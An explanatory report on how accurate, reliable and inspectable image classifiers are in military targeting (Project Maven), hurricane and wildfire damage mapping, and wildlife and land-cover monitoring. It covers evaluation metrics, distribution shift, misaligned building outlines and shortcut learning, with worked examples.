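# Reliability and Inspectability of AI Classifiers in Defence Intelligence, Disaster Response and Environmental Monitoring

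## What these systems do and what it means to inspect them

A learned classifier is a computer model that labels inputs using patterns learned from labelled examples. Given a satellite image, it may return "truck", "damaged building" or "forest". Some classifiers, called detectors, also mark where the object is in the image. Armed forces use classifiers to search drone video and satellite images for vehicles and launchers. Relief organisations use them to count damaged buildings after a storm or earthquake, and environmental scientists use them to map forests, crops and wildlife. In all three fields, sensors produce far more imagery than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from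 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

### One image, from sensor to action

After Hurricane Melissa made landfall in Jamaica on 28 October 2025, the Microsoft AI for Good Research Lab, which maps damage for relief organisations, ran satellite images of the Black River and Montego Bay areas through its web platform, HASTE. The paper *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes each step. Most systems in defence intelligence and environmental monitoring follow much the same sequence.

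The sensor sets limits that no later step can remove. An ordinary satellite camera records reflected sunlight, which cloud blocks, so cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 building outlines in the Black River scene. Radar satellites work through cloud and at night, but they record the roughness and structure of surfaces, not their colour. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Huang and Hu, 2026) also lists hyperspectral cameras, which split light into hundreds of narrow bands, and lidar, which measures height with laser pulses.

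Next, the software preprocessed the pictures by stitching them into one map-aligned file and overlaying building outlines from an open map database. The classifier then gave every pixel one of four labels: building, damaged, cloud or background. Within each outline, the software computed the share of usable pixels labelled "damaged", so a house with 40 damaged pixels out of 100 usable ones scores 0.4.

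A person must choose the threshold score above which a building is listed as damaged. A threshold of 0.8 misses many damaged houses, and lowering it to 0.2 catches more of them but also produces more false alarms. Human reviewers judged a sample of buildings by eye, and the lab compared their judgements with the classifier's results to estimate that 31,000 buildings were damaged in the Black River area, with a 95% confidence interval of 26,000 to 37,000. Organisations such as the American Red Cross and the World Food Programme receive maps of this kind to help them decide where to send rescue teams and shelter. Robinson and colleagues say the maps help set priorities but do not replace checks on the ground.

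### The military version: Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military work, beginning with drone video that analysts had no time to watch. People often use the name "Maven" for both its automatic target recognition and Maven Smart System (MSS). The automatic target recognition consists of computer-vision models that find and label objects in imagery. MSS is the software platform, built by the data company Palantir, on which users view those labels alongside other information. The Pentagon's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) blurs the difference in a one-line description on its website, which presents MSS as a platform for "real-time object detection".

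According to CSIS, a detection appears on the user's screen as a yellow box in a live drone or satellite feed. MSS places it on a shared map with data from other sources. The installation at US Central Command had 179 such sources in 2024. Without leaving the program, the user can validate the label, select the object as a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the first part of this process in public in March 2026, saying, "left click, right click, left click. Magically, it becomes a detection." A wrong label can pass through the same steps just as easily. CSIS argues that MSS speeds up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour, but the measurements it cites cover time and staff, not errors.

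*Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that every US combatant command used the system by March 2026. NATO allies also use it. The number of users is less certain. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, counted 20,000 active users of "NGA Maven" in May 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). CSIS gives the same figure for MSS and infers about 80,000 a year later from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The system's uses have also spread to logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), and a photograph published by GovCIO Media & Research shows the Alaska National Guard demonstrating Maven during its response to storms in November 2025.

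From 2022, NGA produced the computer-vision models while the CDAO paid for the MSS licences. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the transfer of MSS's administration and oversight from NGA to the CDAO. His memo also set an end-of-September deadline for making MSS a program of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with a place in the Pentagon's budget (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). On 13 November, the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Eleven days later, its spokespersons would not confirm who directs the MSS programme (Vincent, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

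The detection models may not have moved with the platform. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's public account of its work, still lists Maven as an active NGA programme whose detections feed several other platforms. Someone who wants to know why a yellow box appeared on the screen may therefore have to ask a different organisation from the one that runs the platform.

Detecting objects in images taken from space is hard. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that an object his agency must identify fills about 0.02% of such an image, whereas a traveller's face fills about 80% of an airport passport camera's view. The object's owners are also often trying to hide it.

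### Mapping land cover

Environmental mapping usually labels every patch of ground, whereas a military search looks for a few objects. Developers often start from EuroSAT, a collection of 27,000 images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. Each image is 64 pixels on a side and has one of ten land-cover labels, such as forest, pasture or river. They train a classifier on these images, cut a new Sentinel-2 scene into patches of the same size, and colour each patch by its predicted label to produce a land-cover map. A map of tree species needs finer labels, which generally require someone to identify the trees in person.

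Huang and Hu note that farmland and forest can look alike from above, and that season, light and weather change how the same vegetation appears to a sensor. A national map contains too many patches for anyone to review one by one. Unless someone checks a sample on the ground, a systematic confusion between plantation and natural forest could remain in the map for years.

### Training, and where the confidence score comes from

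Before deep learning, engineers chose what a program should measure in an image, such as how often bright pixels sit beside dark ones or which way the edges run. A fitting procedure then set the weight given to each measurement. In a modern neural network, the fitting procedure also determines what to measure.

One of the two methods in HASTE is small enough to write out. A large vision model, trained beforehand on other images, turns each building into a list of numbers x, called features. The analyst clicks on a few buildings and marks each one damaged or intact. The software looks for a weight for every feature (the list w) and a constant b, and computes for each building

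z = w·x + b  and  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where w·x means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the products. The result p lies between 0 and 1 and is the confidence score for "damaged": z = 0 gives 0.5, and z = 2 gives 0.88. To find good weights the software charges itself for errors. With y = +1 for a building the analyst marked damaged and y = −1 for an intact one, each labelled building costs log(1 + e^(−yz)). At z = 2 that is 0.13 if the building really carries the "damaged" label and 2.13 if it does not, so confident mistakes cost the most. The software adjusts the weights a few hundred times, each time in the direction that lowers the average cost, with a small extra charge for large weights.

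Nobody tells the program what damage looks like. Training produces a list of numbers, and in this case one could print all of them. Printing them would be of limited help, because the features are outputs of another model and do not have names like "missing roof". HASTE's other method, which the lab used in Jamaica, fits a deep network with millions of weights.

The same arithmetic produces the confidence score, which is not a record of past success. HASTE begins scoring the buildings in view once the analyst has labelled three of them, and a 0.9 at that stage looks the same as a 0.9 after three hundred labels. Only testing can show whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that outputs scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Scores can also measure different things. The 0.4 in the Jamaican example was the damaged share of a roof, not a 40% chance of damage.

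The labels come from people, and NGA planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling. New labels also come from analysts' work. Rear Admiral Michael Baker of NGA said in June 2026, as MeriTalk reported, that computer vision runs over an image before the analyst studies it and that the analyst's observations then go back into the AI systems. If an analyst accepts a wrong label, the error can end up in the training data.

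### Counting hits and misses

Analysts measure how often a classifier is right by comparing its labels with reference data, which are higher-quality labels from field visits or expert reading. After a tornado struck Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023, the Microsoft lab checked its damage map against field observations and found a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.80. The counts below, for a town of 1,000 buildings, are invented to match those figures.

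| | Damaged in reference data | Intact in reference data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: "damaged" | 172 | 28 | 200 |
| Classifier: "intact" | 43 | 757 | 800 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 172 of 200, or 86%. Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier finds, here 172 of 215, or 80%. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, here 93%. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that called every building intact would score 78.5% without finding any damaged ones. Buyers therefore tend to ask for several measures. UxSAI (2025) asked for computer-vision models with precision, recall and F1 all above 85%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 83% in this table, so the imaginary classifier would meet the requirement for precision but not for recall or F1.

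All of these figures depend on the reference data. In Jamaica, reviewers labelled the validation sample by looking at imagery, so the published precision and recall measure agreement with an expert's reading of the scene. A house with a sound roof and a wrecked interior looks intact to both the classifier and the expert, so it is counted as a correct classification.

### Accuracy, reliability, inspectability and traceability

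Someone who calls a classifier trustworthy may mean that it has any of four properties, and evidence for one is at best weak evidence for the others.

Accuracy, which here includes precision and recall, describes performance on one set of cases against one set of reference data. Reliability is whether that performance holds when the place, season, sensor or target changes. In Jamaica the lab used one workflow after one storm, but no single pair of numbers describes the system's performance. On validation samples, recall and precision were 96% and 82% in Black River, 86% and 71% in Montego Bay, and 76% and 91% on aerial photographs of St Elizabeth parish. Drawing on her time as NGA's director for analysis, Pierson (2026) says in *Sensing the Threat* that models used for targeting need validation "across sensors, conditions, and time". NGA says that Maven has helped improve its models to "meet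 or exceed" human performance, but does not give the conditions under which this was measured.

Inspectability is the degree to which people can find out which evidence a model used for a decision and check that finding. For example, a coloured overlay that highlights the turret of a tank suggests that the turret drove the label. An analyst could check this by editing out the turret, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, and seeing whether the label changes.

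Traceability concerns the data behind an output, including which image was used, when it was taken, which map it was joined to and who supplied the labels. A classifier can classify the image correctly while the software assigns the result to a house that no longer exists, because the building outlines are years old. Studying the model's weights would not reveal this error. Pierson reports that imagery for intelligence analysis must meet provenance standards, but that there is "limited doctrine" on handling confidence scores, uncertainty and auditability once a model is in operational use.

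Of the four, inspectability has the least obvious value, because it is unclear what knowing the grounds for a decision adds to knowing how often the system has been right. Pierson, who considers the technology mature and slow adoption the real problem, remarks that intelligence agencies often hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts, expecting it to be accurate, explainable and robust to deception at once. A stronger argument, which she does not make, is that if tests covered every condition of use, their error counts would already include any errors caused by bad grounds, and explaining the decisions could not change those counts.

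Tests rarely cover that much, and even when the total is correct, a user may not know which results to check. After the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, outside researchers compared the Microsoft lab's damage map with the true state of health facilities. The map correctly labelled 94% of the undamaged facilities but identified only 43% of the damaged ones (its recall). A relief planner can tell from these figures that the label "intact" is unreliable, but not which buildings are mislabelled. Robinson and colleagues suggest a likely reason, which is that the software ignored rubble outside a building's outline when assessing that building. A planner who knows this can recheck "intact" buildings with debris around them, and pooling the predictions over an area raised recall to 71%, though with more false alarms. But the lab could identify this cause because people had written the outline rule. Nobody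 wrote the rules the network used to label pixels, so any explanation of its labels has to be inferred from its behaviour and may be wrong.

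## How accuracy changes with a new sensor, place or event

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Some shift is unavoidable because location and lighting vary from one storm to the next. Shift reduces accuracy when it changes the features the model uses to assign labels, and the model's confidence score is not a reliable sign that this has happened.

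A classifier can be as confident about an unfamiliar input as a familiar one, because the formula that turns features into a score has no term for how much an image differs from the training images. Suppose an invented model has a single feature x, the amount of jagged texture on a roof, and calculates its confidence in "damaged" from z = 2x − 3. A torn roof in a sharp drone photograph has x = 2.5, so z is 2 and the confidence is 0.88. If someone shrinks the photograph before sending it, the jagged edges blur, x drops to 0.5 and z becomes −2. The same roof then scores 0.12, which amounts to 88% confidence that it is intact.

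### What can change in an image

An oblique image of a missile on its launcher shows the missile's side and full height. The same missile may appear as a narrow strip or a small circle from directly overhead. A detector trained only on side views has no examples of either shape.

Resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers, determines which details an image can show. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) gives typical resolutions of 2 to 5 cm per pixel for small-drone imagery and 30 to 50 cm for satellite imagery. A roof 10 metres wide spans 200 to 500 pixels in such a drone image and 20 to 33 in a satellite image.

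The same object can look different depending on the season and time of day. Snow hides the outline of a vehicle, and a low sun throws shadows across roofs and roads. Terrain and building style can also affect accuracy because the training data may not contain them. Training data from flat coastal towns has no examples of houses on mountainsides, and data from areas of detached homes has few examples of long factory roofs.

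Misalignment between image and map can make a result wrong even when the network labels every pixel correctly. If the outline of a ten-metre-wide house sits five metres too far east, the calculation leaves out half the house and includes a strip of lawn or road instead.

### Changes in frequency and in meaning

In most of these cases only the inputs change. The distribution of images, P(x), differs from that in the training data, but the probability of each label given the image, P(y | x), stays the same, where x is the image and y is the correct label. An expert could easily label the new images using the old definitions.

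Class frequencies, P(y), can also change while each class looks the same as before. In the imaginary town used earlier, 215 of 1,000 buildings were damaged and the classifier's precision was 86%. Suppose we apply the classifier to a town where only 20 of 1,000 buildings are damaged, and its recall and rate of false alarms among intact buildings stay the same. It finds 16 of the damaged buildings and raises about 35 false alarms, so precision falls to 31% only because damage is rarer. Moving the threshold can partly correct this, once someone has estimated how common damage is.

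A change in what the label means, P(y | x), is harder to notice. A drone photograph can show missing shingles that no satellite image resolves, so a roof labelled intact from a satellite image may be labelled "minor damage" from a drone photograph. Manzini, Perali and Murphy warn that damage labels from the two sources follow significantly different distributions, and they advise against training a model on one source and running it on the other, even after shrinking the drone images to match. Labels made from the air also disagree with inspections on the ground. Someone has to decide which definition the users need and relabel the data to fit it, because adding more images with the old labels does not help.

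### A general's account of a failed test

A real change of conditions usually brings several differences at once, which makes the cause of a failure hard to identify. The best-known military example is a test of an experimental target-recognition program, described in 2021 by Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor searching at a slant for a single surface-to-surface missile, then from another sensor searching for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90% confident, and he blamed the training data.

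This is a general's spoken account, without published data. Defense One's article does not name the program, give the number of images or explain whether 25% was the share of alerts that were correct or the share of missiles found. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from the account which change caused the drop in accuracy. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One describes only a test. The story shows that a program can be badly wrong and highly confident at once, but it can't be used to predict how much accuracy would drop in another system.

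The obvious remedy is more training images, but Defense One explains that the armed forces find these difficult to get. They may have plenty of imagery from one viewpoint and very little from any other, and photographs of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to collect than photographs of pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with synthetic images, which may differ from real ones in ways that affect the model's performance.

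### Maven's published accuracy figures

The available accuracy figures for Maven are old, and most people know them second-hand. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. DailyAI's *Modern battlefields have become a breeding ground for experimental AI weaponry* takes the same figures from the Kyiv Independent, which also cited Bloomberg, but says that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow.

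The figures probably come from a magazine article by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. She says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that she began writing about the project in about 2023, when she saw an unclassified demonstration of Maven Smart System at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. If the figures cover only tanks, it is a mistake to call them Maven's overall accuracy. Neither retelling includes the human score in snow, so the drop to 30% may partly reflect images that people could not read either.

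Manson describes one likely cause of poor performance in a podcast interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). She says that at the start of Russia's invasion in 2022, Maven's AI "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". US forces gathered more satellite images, pressed their suppliers for better algorithms and had the models retrained overnight. The long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv supplied the examples, but few military targets would provide them so readily.

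There are conflicting reports of Maven's accuracy in its first months. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report of about 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and buildings a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, says detections for special operators in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. These reports could both be true if they describe different places or use different measures, but an outsider cannot reconcile them without the underlying counts.

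These figures are out of date because the models have changed. In 2024 NGA announced a pilot programme to accredit computer-vision models for robustness and reliability (DefenseScoop, 2024). MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* later reported that two models had passed, one of them in Maven. Accreditation means that a model met the agency's criteria, but it does not provide a published accuracy figure for snow. Air Force Times was still relying on the 2024 figures two years later, and Kraus notes that Maven has for years been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

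### Hurricanes Debby and Helene

Civilian teams publish far more than military teams about what went wrong. When Hurricanes Debby and Helene struck Florida in August and September 2024, Florida State University crews flew small drones for the state's emergency response team, and Texas A&M University researchers ran a damage classifier on the images. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) describe the operation in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning Damage Assessment System*. As far as they know, emergency managers had never before used such a system with small drones during a response.

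After each flight, mapping software stitched the photographs into an orthomosaic, a large image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. As in Jamaica, a neural network labelled the pixels and the software summarised the labels within existing building outlines. Here, each building received one rating on the Joint Damage Scale, which runs from "no damage" through "minor" and "major" to "destroyed", with "un-classified" as a fifth option. The team turned the ratings into map files and damage counts. After Debby, it added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses because the one mapping specialist at an emergency operations centre had been overwhelmed.

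The researchers had trained the network on 17,624 building labels from six disasters and tested it on 4,092 buildings from four others. Its macro F1 was 0.554, against 0.175 for random guessing, so they had reason to expect errors. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The test images were similar in resolution to the training images, but the field images varied much more in resolution, as these figures from the field report show (the last column is calculated from the others).

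| Place and storm | Ground width per pixel | File size | Pixels across a 10 m roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branford, Florida (Debby) | 4.51 cm | 14.10 GB | 222 |
| Mayo, Florida (Helene) | 1.65 cm | 7.01 GB | 606 |
| Dekle Beach, Florida (Helene) | 25.3 cm | 0.015 GB | 40 |
| Tioga County, Pennsylvania (Debby's remnants; crewed aircraft) | 9–11 cm | 456 GB | 91–111 |

The image of Dekle Beach was coarse because someone downsampled the orthomosaic (reduced its resolution) to get it to emergency managers sooner over the disaster area's poor wireless links. This was sensible for people, who could still make out a partly collapsed house, but the image was far coarser than anything in the classifier's training data. A test covering every drone, camera and flying height would have missed this problem, because the resolution was reduced after the flight.

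Team members inspected all output before delivery. They judged the Dekle Beach labels invalid and withheld them, so emergency managers had a picture of the town but no automated assessment. After the field crews had gone home, the researchers obtained the full-resolution image and ran the model again. The labels changed for 82.6% of the buildings.

The researchers compared two sets of model output with each other, not with reference data, so the 82.6% is a rate of disagreement and not an error rate. When two labels for one building differ, at least one must be wrong. The error rates of the two runs must therefore add up to at least 82.6%, so at least one run was wrong on 41.3% or more of the buildings. It was probably the run on the downsampled image, but the comparison cannot prove this. Labels that match may also be wrong, since both runs could make the same mistake. The figure also gives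 a change from "no damage" to "minor damage" the same weight as a change from "no damage" to "destroyed".

At Dekle Beach, the researchers also measured how misaligned building outlines affect the model's labels. They corrected the outlines of 46 buildings by hand, moving them by an average of about 31 pixels, and ran the model with the original and corrected outlines. The two sets of labels disagreed for 39.1% of the buildings. If the earlier comparison and this one both covered those 46 buildings, their percentages correspond to 38 and 18 buildings respectively, a small sample from a single community.

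Manzini and colleagues describe the 39.1% figure as label disagreement in the field report, but *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments*, from the same group, says that misalignment degraded performance by at least 39.1%. That paper's test results suggest a smaller loss, with macro F1 falling from 0.554 with aligned outlines to 0.524 with unaligned ones. The outlines in Dekle Beach may have been worse than those in the test set, but without reference data nobody can say how much they reduced accuracy.

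The researchers applied the same model to photographs of flood damage in Pennsylvania, taken from a crewed aircraft. They later described its performance there as weak and thought the most likely reason was the mountains, which are absent from the training data. That is plausible, but the aircraft and the image resolution had also changed.

### The 2026 exercise in Florida and Missouri

On 19 May 2026, Florida State University ran CURSE'26, a full-scale exercise in which agencies in Florida and Missouri flew drones over their own areas and sent the images to a central team in Tallahassee. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment from the CURSE'26 Exercise* how the classifier, by then named CLARKE, performed on nine new orthomosaics containing 320 buildings. After its disappointing results in Pennsylvania, they were surprised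 that it worked in Missouri. Its micro F1 was 0.834 without manual correction of building outlines. Micro F1 pools all the buildings before scoring and equals accuracy when every building receives exactly one label.

Intact buildings inflate this score, as they did in the imaginary town. Only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so labelling every building "no damage" could have scored up to about 0.90. A score of 0.834 implies about 53 wrong labels, at least 22 of which must have been on buildings where a manual check had found no damage. The exercise mainly showed how often the classifier labels intact buildings correctly, and could hardly show whether it finds wrecked ones in Missouri.

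Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was a realistic test of the workflow but not of the model. They still conclude that building assessment with CLARKE is mature and should perform well in new places, but 31 damaged buildings are too few to support that conclusion. They had also replaced the building network used in 2024 with one of a different design, so the new model, as well as the place, may have contributed to the better result in Missouri.

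Some failures remained. One outline covered an entire apartment complex, an error in the map data that no classifier could correct. The network labelled a long manufacturing building "un-classified" although it had no obvious damage, possibly because the training data contain few large buildings. It gave other buildings the same label in images taken early or late in the day, probably because of shadows. The researchers advise crews to fly near midday or under cloud if they can.

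CLARKE's road classifier did much worse, marking 35.3% of about 50 km of road as damaged when manual inspection suggested about 5%. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged length came from one dense urban scene. Misalignment seems to have been the main cause. Where the map line for a divided road lay off the carriageway, the software labelled the planted strip beside the carriageway as broken road. Shadows and dark tar surfaces also triggered "total damage" labels on intact roads. The researchers judged the road classifier unfit for operational use.

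### Labelling a small local sample during the event

Responders can train a new model on imagery of the current disaster rather than reuse an old one. The HASTE platform, which Microsoft's lab used in Jamaica, takes this approach. Robinson and colleagues argue that a model trained on past disasters is poorly suited to the first hours of a new one, because the sensor, resolution and viewing angle have all changed and clear imagery from before the event may not exist. An analyst who labels part of the new image gives the model training examples with the right sensor, season and building style.

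In HASTE's slower method, the analyst draws polygons around damaged buildings, intact buildings and background, and a network trains on that scene alone. One round of labelling, training and review takes one to two hours. The analyst can also outline a large area that is clearly undamaged. The software then adds the average predicted probability of damage in that area to the training loss, which discourages false alarms there without the analyst having to label each house. The faster method, the logistic regression described earlier, needs only a few clicks on buildings and retrains in seconds.

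The lab tested the faster method on xBD, a public collection of labelled satellite images from 19 disasters. It measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen damaged building scores higher than a randomly chosen intact one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best versions reached 0.84 with labels for 1% of the training buildings (a few dozen per disaster) and about 0.92 with labels for half of them. A conventional network trained on all the labels reached 0.88.

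These results show that a model can do well with few labels, but they do not directly measure how much local labels improve on an old model. The conventional network had also trained on buildings from the disasters in the test, though not from the same scenes. HASTE's default feature extractor was the weakest of the six tested, scoring 0.70 with 1% of the labels. The lab did not run the comparison for the slower method used in Jamaica. Building outlines also line up with the images better in xBD than in most real responses.

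Field results vary widely even with local training. After the 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, Hawaii, the lab had imagery at 9 a.m. and delivered a map by 1 p.m., with 99% recall and 96% precision on its validation sample. The Jamaican maps described earlier did less well, perhaps because burned houses are easier to recognise from above than storm-damaged ones. Local labels cannot recover damage that is invisible in the image or correct an outdated outline.

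Using a new local model for each image also makes comparisons over time difficult. The lab mapped Toamasina, Madagascar, in February 2026, after Cyclone Gezani, and mapped part of the city again in March. It estimated that 55% of the larger buildings were damaged in the first map and 43% in the second. Many buildings changed from "damaged" to "undamaged". Repairs and cleared debris could explain that, but so could different visibility or differences between the two models, like those between the two runs in Dekle Beach. Robinson and colleagues say telling these causes apart would require aligned images and validated error rates.

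Adapting a classifier to a new place or event depends above all on having local examples to label. After a hurricane, an analyst can find thirty damaged houses in minutes. Someone searching for a rare missile launcher may have no local example, and the launcher's owner will try to prevent anyone from getting one. Even when labels are plentiful, they may all come from one accessible or cloud-free district and leave the rest of the city unrepresented. A model fitted closely to one scene can also learn patterns that are coincidental to that scene, such as judging a house from the state of its neighbours, and more labels from the same streets would only reinforce the pattern.

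## How a classifier can be right for the wrong reason

A shortcut is a cue that tends to appear with the correct label in the training data but is not what the label means. A classifier that relies on one gives correct answers as long as the cue and the label keep appearing together. After a hurricane, for example, most wrecked houses are near other wrecked houses, so a classifier could score well by judging the damage to the street and largely ignoring the house itself.

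### How training gives weight to a shortcut

Training lowers the average cost of errors on the labelled examples, and nothing in the cost formula separates evidence from coincidence. Take an invented set of buildings, half of them damaged, and a model with two features. The first, x₁, is +1 if the roof looks torn and −1 if it looks whole. The images are blurred, so x₁ matches the true label for only 80% of buildings. The second, x₂, is +1 if most neighbouring buildings are damaged and −1 if most are intact, and it matches the label for 95%. If the two features err independently, the weights with the lowest average cost are the logarithms of each feature's odds of being right, ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The model is then

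z = 1.39x₁ + 2.94x₂.

A house with a torn roof on an intact street has x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1. Its z is about −1.6, so the confidence in "damaged" is 0.17 and the model labels the house intact. Because the second weight is larger, the model always labels a building according to the condition of its neighbours, so the label is correct only when the building's own condition matches theirs.

A test set from the same source has the same 95% agreement between buildings and neighbours, so the model scores 95%. A version that used only the roof would score 80%, so a developer who compared the two would sensibly keep the model that uses neighbours. That is the right choice if every future disaster has the same mix of buildings, but the test does not measure how accurate the model would be on a different mix.

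When several cues predict the label, deep networks tend to use the ones that are easiest to fit, such as a background texture or a watermark. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call this "simplicity bias". They cite a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays, which predicted the label because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Validation images usually contain the same correlation, so a model that relies on it still scores well in every round of model selection.

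In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) deliberately produced this effect with sound recordings. They trained networks to recognise five kinds of sound, including liquid. In one training set, every liquid clip also contained a woman speaking, and the other clips did not. They scored each network by averaging its recall for liquid and its recall for everything else, so guessing would score 0.5. The network trained on this set scored 0.85 on test clips with the same pairing but 0.58 when the liquid clips had no speech. A second network, trained on liquid clips without speech, scored 0.83 on those speechless clips. Testing each network only on clips like its own training data would therefore have favoured the first.

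Networks do not learn every available shortcut. Removing the accompanying sound caused a significant drop in score for four of the five pairings that Bolaños and colleagues built, but not for dogs with ticking clocks. Each test set had only about 50 clips per class, so the individual scores are uncertain by roughly 0.06.

### The tank story

The best-known example of a shortcut probably never happened. In the usual telling, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. It seemed to work perfectly until someone noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the ones without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions dating back to 1992, traces none of them to a primary source. The versions differ on the decade, the army and whether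 the tanks were photographed in sun or cloud.

The tank story probably began with a question from the audience at a talk. In an email published in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested that the network was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone checked. The talk may have been about a real project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who looked for tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Kanal later wrote that their method worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports.

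According to the essay, the story exaggerates the danger, partly because developers now brighten and darken training images at random, which makes overall brightness a poor cue. This addresses the brightness problem, but it leaves whatever is behind or beside the object in place, so a classifier can still rely on those surroundings. Researchers have measured how much they matter.

### Animals and their backgrounds

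Camera traps are fixed cameras that take a picture when heat or movement triggers them. Each camera's background hardly changes between pictures, so a network can learn to associate a species with the bushes behind it. Beery, Van Horn and Perona tested this in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), using 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken on other days at those locations and on images from nine new locations with a similar mix of species.

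The classifier mislabelled 19% of the images from familiar locations and 41% from new ones. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. Cropping cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 12, but the error rate at new locations was still more than twice as high. Using all the cropped images from the training locations, instead of a quarter of them, raised accuracy at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%. *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps* reports a similar drop, from over 95% accuracy at familiar locations to about 70% at new ones.

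These results make the background a likely cause of the errors, but they don't measure how much it contributes. A new location also changes the lighting and the camera angle. Cropping removes some of the scenery, but not all of it, and also makes the animal larger in the image.

In *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset*, Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues (2025) measured more directly how well the background alone predicts behaviour. They paired 5,070 short videos of wild chimpanzees with videos of the same places without a chimpanzee. They trained networks to recognise behaviour from the empty videos alone, giving each empty video the label of its paired chimpanzee video, and tested the networks on chimpanzee videos. They scored the networks by mean average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and averages it over the behaviours.

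At familiar locations, a network that processes still frames scored 41 after training on videos with chimpanzees and 30 after training on empty scenes, while guessing from the frequency of each behaviour scored 15. At new locations both versions scored 18, so including chimpanzees in the training videos gave no advantage. A network that also processes movement did better at new locations, scoring 31 after training with chimpanzees and 21 without them. Some reliance on scenery is reasonable, because a chimpanzee needs a tree to climb.

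Larger models and more varied training data have reduced the problem at many sites. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran BioCLIP 2, a model that covers more than 800,000 species, on images from 546 camera traps without first training it on images from those sites. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 of the traps but between 50% and 80% at another 162.

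Training on a site's own images did not reliably help. For 20 of the cameras, Jeon and colleagues retrained the model on everything the camera had recorded so far and tested it on the next period. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. Adjusting fewer weights and counting rare species more heavily raised it to 82.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to the scarcity of some species and to changes in the scenery and the visiting animals, so it does not isolate the effect of a background shortcut. It still shows that training on local labels can make a model less accurate when the site keeps changing.

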